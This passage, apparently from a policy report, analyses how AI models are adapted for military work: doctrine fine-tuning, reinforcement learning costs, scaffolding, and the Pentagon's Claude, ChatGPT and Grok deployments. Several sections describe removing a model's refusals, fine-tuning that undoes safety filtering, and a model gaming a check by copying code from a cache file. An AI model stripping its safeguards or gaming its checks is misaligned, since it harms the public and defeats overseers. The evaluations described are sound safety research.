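| Cyber (142) | 24% more, tie | 39% more, tie | 9% fewer, tie |
| General military (5,000) | 5% more, loss | 5% fewer, win | 5% fewer, win |

In total, the tuned model had three wins, two losses and seven ties, though it is small enough to run on a laptop. It also kept nearly all its general ability. The team compared it with the untuned gpt-oss-20b on six public tests at each of the three reasoning settings and found no significant difference in 17 of the 18 comparisons. In the other, school mathematics at low reasoning, the tuned model made about 29 percent more errors.

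### Weaknesses in the comparison

The team says its model matches or exceeds GPT-5 "with 95%+ statistical significance", apart from the two losses. This misreads the ties, which mean only that the test did not detect a difference between the two models. That happens easily with few questions. On the cyber set, EdgeRunner 20B made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 at medium reasoning and still tied, because the standard errors there run from 41 to 75 percentage points. Standard errors that large on 142 questions suggest that GPT-5 got only about ten wrong, so a few different answers would have changed the result.

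Twelve comparisons will also sometimes produce a significant result by chance. Under the usual strict correction for this, only three of the five significant results would remain, one win and both losses.

The developer wrote the tests and keeps them secret for national security reasons, although American service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. It also withholds the actual scores, so readers can't tell whether a model that makes 5 percent fewer errors than GPT-5 gets nearly everything right or a great deal wrong.

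A more serious problem is that most of the test questions came from the same pipeline as the training data, with different instructions. The team removed questions that closely matched training examples, but does not report keeping the underlying documents separate. Training on 1.6 million records from that pipeline would have taught EdgeRunner 20B what counts as a complete answer there, as well as the doctrine itself. GPT-5 got only the questions, with no instructions about what sort of answer the examiners wanted. EdgeRunner 20B's three wins were all on sets that the pipeline helped to write, and it never won on the cyber questions, which were written without the pipeline. With only 142 questions, this doesn't prove that some of the advantage came from the style of the answers, but it is what one would expect if it did.

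The marking could add to the effect. Another model, Selene 1, marked each response correct, partly correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer. Models used this way can give credit for wording that resembles the reference, and the team doesn't report checking Selene 1's marks against those of human experts.

FitzGerald and colleagues report no military scores for gpt-oss-20b before they fine-tuned it, so readers cannot tell how much of the result came from the fine-tuning and how much from OpenAI's original training.

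Finally, the questions are about doctrine. The published samples cover how artillery units provide counterfire under electronic attack and how ethical hacking makes an organisation more resilient, and a paragraph from a manual would answer them well. None of them requires the model to find a launcher in an image, break into a network or choose between two plans on incomplete reports, the uses that would worry a rival government. The result is good evidence that a small team can put a large amount of military reference knowledge into a small offline model without degrading it, but not that the model matches GPT-5 in military work.

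### Comparable models in 2026

Park and colleagues' training raised multiple-choice accuracy on their own test of doctrine and defence news from 72 to 86 percent, and the average mark for written answers from 56 to 65 out of 100. The stage on raw documents used only 4 of the 166 chip-hours but appears to have helped. The model scored 80 percent on multiple choice with supervised fine-tuning alone and 85 percent with both stages.

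The tuned model also beat Qwen3-30B, which has more weights in total but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. GPT-5 remained clearly ahead, with 92 percent and an average mark of 72. The test may have favoured GPT-5, since the team used that model to decide which questions were good enough to keep. Five practitioners from a defence company audited 400 of the questions and accepted all of them, but a question could fail one criterion and still be accepted. Park and colleagues took more care than FitzGerald and colleagues to keep test passages out of the training data.

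The project shows that converting a model for military use depends little on where the model comes from. A South Korean defence company paid for nearly all of the work, which used American military manuals to adapt a Chinese company's model.

EdgeRunner AI has since moved to data that outsiders cannot download. IC News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* reprints the company's August 2026 announcement of EdgeRunner-Camo, which it fine-tuned with the army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. Some of the data came from CamoGPT, an army chatbot the centre began prototyping in 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2026). *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, puts the material at 1.4 million conversations containing 17.7 million messages. The team removed personal information, questions with no military content and questions that a model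 could not answer without outside tools.

The company reports up to 37 percent fewer errors on six new army tests. That figure is the best result, and the announcement does not name the model used for comparison. The data matters more than the score, because records of what soldiers ask are closer to real use than questions a model generates from a manual.

### What fine-tuning adds

The clearest gain from fine-tuning is in military knowledge. Ruiz and Sell asked TRACLM and Zephyr, a general model built on the same base, for the army's eight principles of sustainment. TRACLM listed them, but Zephyr made up a plausible list. In answer to a follow-up question about supplying an armoured brigade, TRACLM correctly identified Class III as fuel and Class V as ammunition, while Zephyr identified them as consumables and repair parts.

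Fine-tuning also changes how a model formats its answers and how it behaves, including which requests it refuses. FitzGerald and colleagues say that refusals that make sense for consumers can interfere with military work, and they were preparing tests to measure and reduce them. The Pentagon also asked OpenAI to reduce such refusals.

Training on public manuals improves a large model less than a small one. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tested models on military rules for matters such as identifying targets and using force, found that the best general models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, scored above 93 percent in most categories. Smaller models such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B mostly scored between 69 and 84 percent. A state with access to a leading model gains little by training it on public doctrine, and would instead fine-tune it on private data or for a particular task.

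None of these projects gave a model much new general ability. The score of Park and colleagues' model on a test of expert-level science rose only from 41.7 to 42.2 percent. When FitzGerald and colleagues added reasoning written by a larger model to their training examples, the results got worse in every case. They concluded that they were adding knowledge rather than improving the model's reasoning. Fine-tuning can teach narrow skills, as in Hickey's example of an army tuning an object recogniser to pick out missiles, but that requires labelled images.

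### Costs outside computing

In most of these projects, the final training run is one of the cheaper parts. TRACLM's last version took 26 hours to train on four chips, and generating the questions and answers brought the total to about 72 hours. A team can also avoid running the chips itself. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* notes that fine-tuning through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service takes only a few programming calls, although the provider then holds the training data and a record of the job.

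Experts' time is harder to buy than chip time. The officers who vetted EdgeRunner's three AI-assisted test sets had to check 5,626 questions. At two minutes each, reading them all once would take about 190 hours, more than all the chip time in Park and colleagues' project. EdgeRunner's team says questions written entirely by experts cost substantially more, which is presumably why it had only 142 of them.

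These projects need few staff by the standards of military programmes. Two people wrote the TRACLM paper and twenty wrote the EdgeRunner paper. According to the U.S. Army's *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*, the CamoGPT team had three service members, four contracted developers and a contracted technical lead. However, the staff need uncommon skills, and even a capable team has to find its settings by trial and error, as EdgeRunner's 40 runs show.

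Secrecy probably adds the most to the cost. In AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, Brandon Stackpole, who manages a programme for classified communications in the US Army, describes fine-tuning in three steps. The model is trained first on unclassified military material, then on classified data on a system with no outside connection, and finally analysts with security clearances correct and rank its answers. He gives no prices, but says the work has to be done in highly secured and expensive computing centres. A commercial team cannot simply hire reviewers for the last step, because they need clearances. Since a model can reproduce passages from its training data, its owners would presumably have to guard the finished weights as closely as the classified documents. Stackpole also wants the finished model to look up and cite a source document for every answer rather than rely on what it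 learned in training.

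## Reinforcement learning on a finished model: what larger budgets buy

Training on manuals taught EdgeRunner's model more army doctrine but did not improve its reasoning. A military organization that wants a model to learn a skill, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, would more likely use reinforcement learning. This usually costs more than supervised fine-tuning, and the largest runs cost more than the model's original training.

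### Tasks, attempts, scores and updates

In reinforcement learning, trainers have to supply tasks and a way to score the model's attempts, rather than reference answers for it to copy. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a detailed public account of this process. Cursor, a San Francisco company that sells a programming tool, made the tool's model by adapting Kimi K2.5, an open-weight general model from China's Moonshot.

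The training software gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug, and a copy of the code in an isolated container. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it decides it has finished. It makes several attempts at each task. The software scores each one, mainly on whether the code works, and shifts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. In simplified form, each attempt contributes:

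change in weights ∝ (score − group average) × gradient of log(probability of the attempt)

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed. The average score is 0.25, and subtracting it gives each success a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

This limits what a late conversion can do. If a model solves a task once in a thousand tries, fewer than 2 percent of 16-attempt groups will include a success, and the computing spent on the rest is wasted. Trainers therefore need tasks that the starting model can sometimes solve, or a way to give partial credit.

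They also need reliable scoring. A break-in on a simulated network is easy to score because the model either retrieves a hidden file or does not. An intelligence assessment has no such check, so a person or another model has to judge it. Even automatic checks can go wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, on the next version of its model, describes asking the model to rebuild features removed from working programs. In one case the model recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file instead of working it out.

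### Sharpening or discovering

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. One test compares how often the model succeeds in a single attempt with how often at least one of many attempts succeeds. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the single-attempt success rate rises and the many-attempt rate stays flat.

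Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran this test on chess, where they could check every move. They pre-trained small models on human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding the models only when every move was right. Single-attempt success rose throughout, but success within 16 attempts stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard ones, it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but also reinforced wrong ones. Cursor got a more favourable result on programming tasks, where both measures rose throughout training.

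The two groups agree that the starting model matters a great deal. In the chess study, models with more pre-training scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. A language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. Before reinforcement learning, Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of code. In a trial on a smaller model, Cursor found that the more of this training a model had received, the better it did in reinforcement learning.

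Supervised training can show a model new facts. Reinforcement learning gives it practice in choosing and ordering steps, but can reward only the steps the model tries.

### Why the attempts use so much computing

During pre-training, a model can learn from every token, and in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord estimates that each one provides about 3 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit for a whole attempt, which may run to 10,000 tokens, or perhaps a million for a task that takes a person an hour or two. Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits and that a bit about success may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a web comment. Even so, a model has to generate a lot of text to learn much from pass-or-fail scores.

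Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes the usual six, for a total of about eight. If a team gives a 70-billion-weight model 100,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, the run takes 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about 20 times the compute in the last section's fine-tuning example and one 700th of the compute used to pre-train Apertus. With a million tokens per attempt, the run takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP, or a seventh of Apertus's pre-training compute.

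By this count, the updates take three quarters of the arithmetic. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) found a similar share in small experiments on mathematics problems. The best runs with simple scoring rules used about 72 percent of their operations for updates. The share fell to about 44 percent when a second model judged the reasoning, because the judging used part of the budget.

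Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, because a model writes an answer one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip idle. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips run at 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pre-training. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in an appendix. At a tenth of peak speed, the job with short attempts would take about 25,000 chip-hours and the one with long attempts about 2.5 million, or about two fifths of the chip-hours used in Apertus's main run. If the updates ran at pre-training speed, generating the attempts would take about three quarters of that time.

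### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, the model EdgeRunner adapted, together with the larger gpt-oss-120b. Before the release, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an adversary with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers trained the model further by reinforcement learning, using OpenAI's own methods, on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking challenges with a command line. They also removed its refusals. The paper describes these methods only in general terms.

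In biology, the converted model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four in-house tests and lower on the other three. On four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology. Most of the improvement came from the model using the browser and answering questions it had previously refused, rather than from new scientific skill.

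The hacking results were weaker. After training on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, the model's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. It still scored below o3, and neither model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. The converted model mostly failed for general reasons, such as giving up too early, mismanaging time and misusing tools. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised by the small gain, because the model had already had a lot of training in this sort of work. They also tried supervised training on a stronger model's successful attempts, and having the model pick the best of several possible next steps. No method added more than four percentage points.

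OpenAI had an interest in finding its model safe to release, but the paper gives reasons to think the result could be wrong in either direction. The team gave the rival open models no extra training, so gpt-oss's lead over them is probably overstated. But the team had only simple tools and few training tasks, none involving previously unknown flaws in real software. An intelligence service with its own collection of such flaws could build better tasks.

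The scores are also out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the cyber ability of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. A state that downloads a model today therefore starts with much more cyber ability than gpt-oss has. The finding that extra training adds little to a model that has already been trained heavily has held up better.

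Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) is a newer test of the same point. Cognition, an American company that makes coding agents, started with Moonshot's later Kimi K3, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning for programming, and trained it further with the same method. Scores on four programming tests rose by 4.5 to 5.8 points. On one of them, SWE-2 came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the hardest, it rose from 21.5 to 27.3 percent, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57.9. The gains were useful to a company that sells a coding tool, but on the hardest test they closed only a small part of the gap with those two models.

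### Leaving knowledge out of pre-training

If a conversion mostly draws on knowledge the model already has, a developer might prevent some uses by keeping that knowledge out of pre-training. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. After refusals were removed from both models in the same way, they did about equally well on biology.

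In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered much more thoroughly and got a different result. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a list, which removed about 8 percent of pre-training documents. A version of the filter that used a small classifier to recheck suspect documents took less than 1 percent as much compute as training.

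The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models still did much worse than an unfiltered model on a test of related knowledge. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, typically fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

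The most likely reason the results differ is that halving a dataset leaves many copies of the same facts elsewhere, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove them all. The models also differ greatly in size and training, so the comparison is rough.

Thorough filtering has two weaknesses against a state. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could answer the questions when given a document containing the answer, and a weapons laboratory has such documents. No defence they tried stopped an attacker who combined the documents with fine-tuning. The fine-tuning attack was also small, at about 17 hours on two chips, and a state could use thousands of times more computation.

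Filtering works best on a distinct body of facts, such as how a class of pathogen behaves, but most uses that worry rival governments depend on general abilities. A developer could hardly remove the knowledge behind hacking without making the model a much worse programmer, and nobody would filter out the ability to summarise reports.

### Post-training budgets since 2024

Until recently, developers spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, using figures of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. The balance changed around September 2024, when developers found ways to benefit from large amounts of reinforcement learning.

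DeepSeek's R1, the best-known early example, was still cheap to train from an existing model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of that training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the starting model. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 buys 147,000 chip-hours, or about 12 days on 512 chips. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* estimates that pre-training the starting model took 2.66 million chip-hours, about 18 times as much.

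By 2026, the proportion had reversed in at least one case. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, its launch graphic attributed about 85 percent of the model's total compute to Cursor's own additional training, according to Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* and *Model Drop* (2026). By that figure, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute to adapt Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot had used to train it. If Moonshot used about as many tokens as the Swiss team did for Apertus, Cursor's share would be roughly 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times the compute used to pre-train Apertus.

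Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, behind Claude Opus 4.7 (67) and GPT-5.5 (65), according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. In its fast mode, it cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7.

The leading laboratories publish much less about how they divide their compute, but their models' scores support the same conclusion. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives figures for Anthropic's pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored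 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pre-training result, so an inspector who knew only the pre-training results would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an Anthropic employee clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, though a reply notes that the company's largest models may exceed it. Anthropic has not published the split between pre-training and post-training. If post-training took only a tenth of a 10²⁶ FLOP budget, it would still use more compute than all of Apertus's pre-training.

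The little evidence available to outsiders suggests that larger budgets bring diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses Ord's reading of a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On that reading, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 33 to 66 percent. Epoch AI warns that the chart's compute axis has no numbers and that methods have probably improved much since. It also notes that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of computing at the time of use.

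Training tasks are another large expense besides computing. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on these tasks and the simulated environments in which models attempt them. Experiments also add to the cost. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for only 10 to 23 percent of research computing costs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. A military team that copied a published recipe could skip many of these experiments, but would still have to build tasks for uses that no company has trained for. Nathan Lambert, who runs the research group Trillium Labs, argues in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that complete post-training at the leading edge is quickly becoming too expensive for most groups, as pre-training had by early 2023.

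### From cheap and narrow to expensive and general

The table lists these conversions in order of chip time. The figures are rough, and those for the simulated skill and the worst-case budget depend on the assumptions above and a price of $2 per chip-hour.

| What the conversion adds | Example | Chip-hours | Equivalent in chips and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of one field | Park and colleagues' model of military doctrine | 166 | 2 or 3 chips for a few days |
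| One skill with short tasks | 100,000 tasks on a 70-billion-weight model | 25,000 | 64 chips for 16 days |
| Step-by-step reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 | 512 chips for 12 days |
| The most a skilled attacker might get from an open model | Budget assumed by Wallace and colleagues | 500,000 to 5 million | 4,096 chips for 5 to 51 days |
| Near-leading ability in a whole profession | Composer 2.5 | Not published | Nearly six times the compute of the original model |

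The first two would be hard to tell from ordinary data-centre work. R1's conversion was larger, but using 512 chips for 12 days is still modest for a company or a government. The worst-case budget overlaps with real pre-training runs, since DeepSeek pre-trained R1's starting model for about $5.3 million. Only a conversion like Cursor's would clearly use as much computing as a major training run, and a state that wanted a model to do a large part of its hackers' work might need one that large.

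Even then, reinforcement learning need not look like a pre-training run, which keeps thousands of chips working in step. Cursor generates attempts and updates the weights on separate groups of machines that run independently. The machines generating attempts are doing inference, as they would when serving customers.

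## Adding tools and scaffolding: a new use with unchanged weights

A military organisation can also convert a model without training it. Scaffolding changes only the software around the weights. Hickey mentions a customer-support language model repurposed for intelligence analysis. The two jobs need the same parts, though they sound very different.

### One model, two assistants

Suppose a router manufacturer runs a support assistant and a naval intelligence office runs an assistant that helps analysts write reports on foreign ships, both using the same weights. The model only takes in and produces text, so other software has to fetch the information it needs and carry out the actions specified in its output.

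The simplest part of that software is the system prompt, and anyone who can write a clear memo can write one.

Document retrieval lets a model answer from documents it never saw in training. The software splits a library into passages of a few hundred words, and a small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question comes in, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists and gives them to the main model along with the question. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gives its staff a version of Google's Gemini that uses document retrieval. According to the department, this version also checks its answers against Google Search.

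The model connects to databases and sensors through tool calls. The system prompt lists the tools and the format for using them. When the model writes a request in that format, say for the record of order 48213, an ordinary program runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A text-only model needs another program to turn a radar signal into words or numbers.

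Finally, a loop lets the model work in steps. The software feeds each result back to the model and prompts it for the next step until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit.

| Component | Router company | Naval intelligence office |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Be polite, discuss only our products, promise no refunds | Compare sources, cite a report for each statement, label guesses |
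| Documents | Manuals and past complaints | Agents' reports and translated intercepts |
| Database | Customer accounts and orders | Ships and their past movements |
| Sensor | Signal log from the customer's router | Log of radar contacts |
| End of the loop | The customer gets an answer or a person takes over | An analyst gets a draft to approve |

An engineer who had built a customer-support assistant could reuse most of its code to build one for military analysts. When a customer complains that the connection drops every evening, the support model looks up the account, finds in the router's log that the failures start at eight, searches the manuals for causes of interference and drafts a reply. Answering an analyst who asks whether a frigate has changed its routine takes similar steps. The model looks up the ship, finds in the radar log that it left port two days early, searches the intercepts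 for that date and drafts a paragraph.

Neither assistant uses any training compute, and answering a question takes little compute. A model with 70 billion weights that takes ten steps and reads 20,000 tokens at each needs 2 × 70 billion × 200,000, or 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. One H100 chip running at a tenth of its peak speed would do this in about five minutes. Pre-training Apertus took more than 200 million times as much compute.

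### Measuring what scaffolding adds

Better tools and more training can both raise a model's score, so researchers can express the value of a tool as an amount of training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure how well a model trained with compute C performs without the improvement.
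2. Measure how well it performs with the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to perform that well without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might answer 40 percent of a set of questions correctly on its own and 55 percent with a web browser. If a model without a browser would need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training to reach 55 percent, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5. Suppose the developer had to fine-tune the model to use the browser, which took 1 percent of the original compute, or 10²² FLOP. Without the browser, the same improvement would have taken another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, 400 times as much.

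One of the cases in the 2023 paper is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much training compute, so fine-tuning Toolformer to use tools improved its results on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

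The paper covers many techniques, some of which change the weights slightly and some not at all. These are typical:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
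| LATS, an agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| WebGPT, fine-tuned to use a browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of test | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A second model picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

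Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning for them usually cost less than 1 percent of the original training. The techniques that needed no training made each answer more expensive, in some cases around 100 times more. That added expense matters little to an intelligence service with one important question, but it matters a lot if the service wants to read every intercept.

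Davidson and colleagues compared results from existing papers rather than running their own experiments. The models in those papers often differed in more than the technique, and they say they have little confidence in any single figure. Each gain also applies only to the test that produced it. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic but not with translation, while more training compute tends to help with everything.

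The figures also come from 2023 models. Developers have since built much of this into training. Cursor's model, for instance, learned to use its tools during reinforcement learning. Asking a current model to reason step by step probably adds much less than it did three years ago, because the model already does so.

Later measurements suggest that the gain from added tools now depends mostly on what the model lacks. In the 2025 biology tests by Wallace and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues, a browser or the right document made up for knowledge the models lacked. Extra software did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking, a skill it had already been heavily trained in.

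An anonymous US official gave a rougher measure in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid subscription to Anthropic's Claude. The official attributed this to missing connections, because the government platform could not work inside an email inbox, run agents or take requests from other software. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, and the models were also different.

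### Claude inside Maven

The best-documented military use of scaffolding is the Maven Smart System, a data platform that the American company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. Anthropic announced that Palantir had integrated Claude into "mission workflows on classified networks", where it helped defence and intelligence organisations process large amounts of data. The South Korean outlet iNews24, summarising a BBC report, says Maven uses Claude to sort and analyse information. According to Anthropic, Claude was the only leading AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems until early 2026.

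Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn statement that Maven had enabled American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report from June 2026 carried by Space War, quotes the statement.

The headline credits Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, but the quoted statement credits Maven as a whole. The statement shows that Grok was part of Maven by mid-June, and the same report says that Claude originally powered the system. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products the day before the war began, but he gave the Pentagon six months to comply, so if the 96 hours fell early in the war, Maven was more likely using Claude. The government also had a reason to play up Grok's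 importance, because it submitted the statement to defend the gas turbines at an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit. None of this shows how much either language model added to Maven's other software, so the 2,000 targets can be credited only to the system as a whole.

Maven's later change of models is better evidence about where its military purpose lies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that all Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier. He added that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster than either. Michael was on one side of a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so the comparison deserves some caution. But Maven kept working after the change, which means that its data feeds, tools and place in the chain of command belonged to the platform rather than the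 model.

### What changed in the Pentagon's versions

Claude in Maven is probably not a clean case of scaffolding, because the military probably used different weights from everyone else. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, records that the military had used dedicated models called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) describes them as custom models that refuse less when dealing with classified material, read intelligence documents better, and are more proficient in languages and dialects important to national security. The company's legal complaint, quoted in Özden's *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (2026), adds that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests about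 military operations or threat analysis.

A system prompt and a looser filter could explain why these models refuse less often, but they would not normally make a model better at a dialect. Anthropic probably trained the models further, although it has not described how. Claude's conversion therefore combined some change to the weights with a great deal of new software around them.

The versions of ChatGPT and Grok that the Pentagon launched on 31 August 2026 look closer to the commercial products. Both run on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that opened in December 2025 with a version of Gemini. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promised a custom version that would run in a government cloud, have safeguards in both the model and the platform, and keep the military's data separate from the company's other systems. The Department of War says that ChatGPT Mil brings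 "a familiar commercial experience" into its secure environment, with chat, files, projects and user-built custom versions. Its release on Grok for Government lists reasoning modes, customisable workspaces, persistent projects and reusable "playbooks". According to the Department, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by the August launch.

Press accounts went further than the official texts. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* called the two products custom variants of the models, and Vincent wrote of "government-tuned" models. The official texts describe where the software runs, who may use it, what data it may handle and which features it has, but they do not mention further training. The accreditation they stress, Impact Level 5, is the highest security level for sensitive but unclassified data, as Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join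 Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* points out that it covers the environment and the information, not the model's accuracy or fitness for a task.

The documented changes are to access, security and terms of use. The weights may also have been changed without any mention of training, especially since the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a tool that rarely refuses. But the launch announcements describe uses such as planning, logistics and procurement, which an unmodified commercial model can already handle.

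### Reallocation

A company that serves a general model to millions of customers has thousands of chips doing inference. In the limiting case, it can reallocate those chips to another task by sending them different requests, without converting anything. Hickey makes a similar point about computing in general, noting that chips assigned to climate modelling could equally run simulations for military planners.

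The 4,096 chips used to train Apertus, running at a tenth of their peak speed, could process about 1.3 million of the ten-step questions described above a day. The computation would be the same for questions from router customers and from naval analysts. For cyber operations, the company or its government would give the model a command line and a list of networks to probe. For AI research, a laboratory would have its agents write code and design experiments, as many laboratories already do.

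Reallocating chips lets a model do more work but does not make it more capable. A model that cannot break into a well-defended network using one chip gains little from ten thousand beyond more attempts. AI research also involves training, not just inference. Denain and Wu found that experiments use most of the research computing at several companies, and many experiments are training runs. A laboratory that moved its chips from customers to research would therefore soon be training models again, though smaller ones.

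Others might also notice the switch, because customers would get slower service or none and the company would lose revenue. If the government wanted the chips and the company objected, the government would have to force it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened something like this in February 2026. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

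A hostile user can avoid these costs by becoming a customer. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces. The American military used a version of Claude in the same year. How much a developer knows about military use depends on who runs the software around the model. Anthropic could report on the Iran-linked user, but the court found that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts at all.

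### Access policy and Claude Mythos Preview

When a general model is already good at something dangerous, its developer may decide how it is used simply by choosing who gets it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

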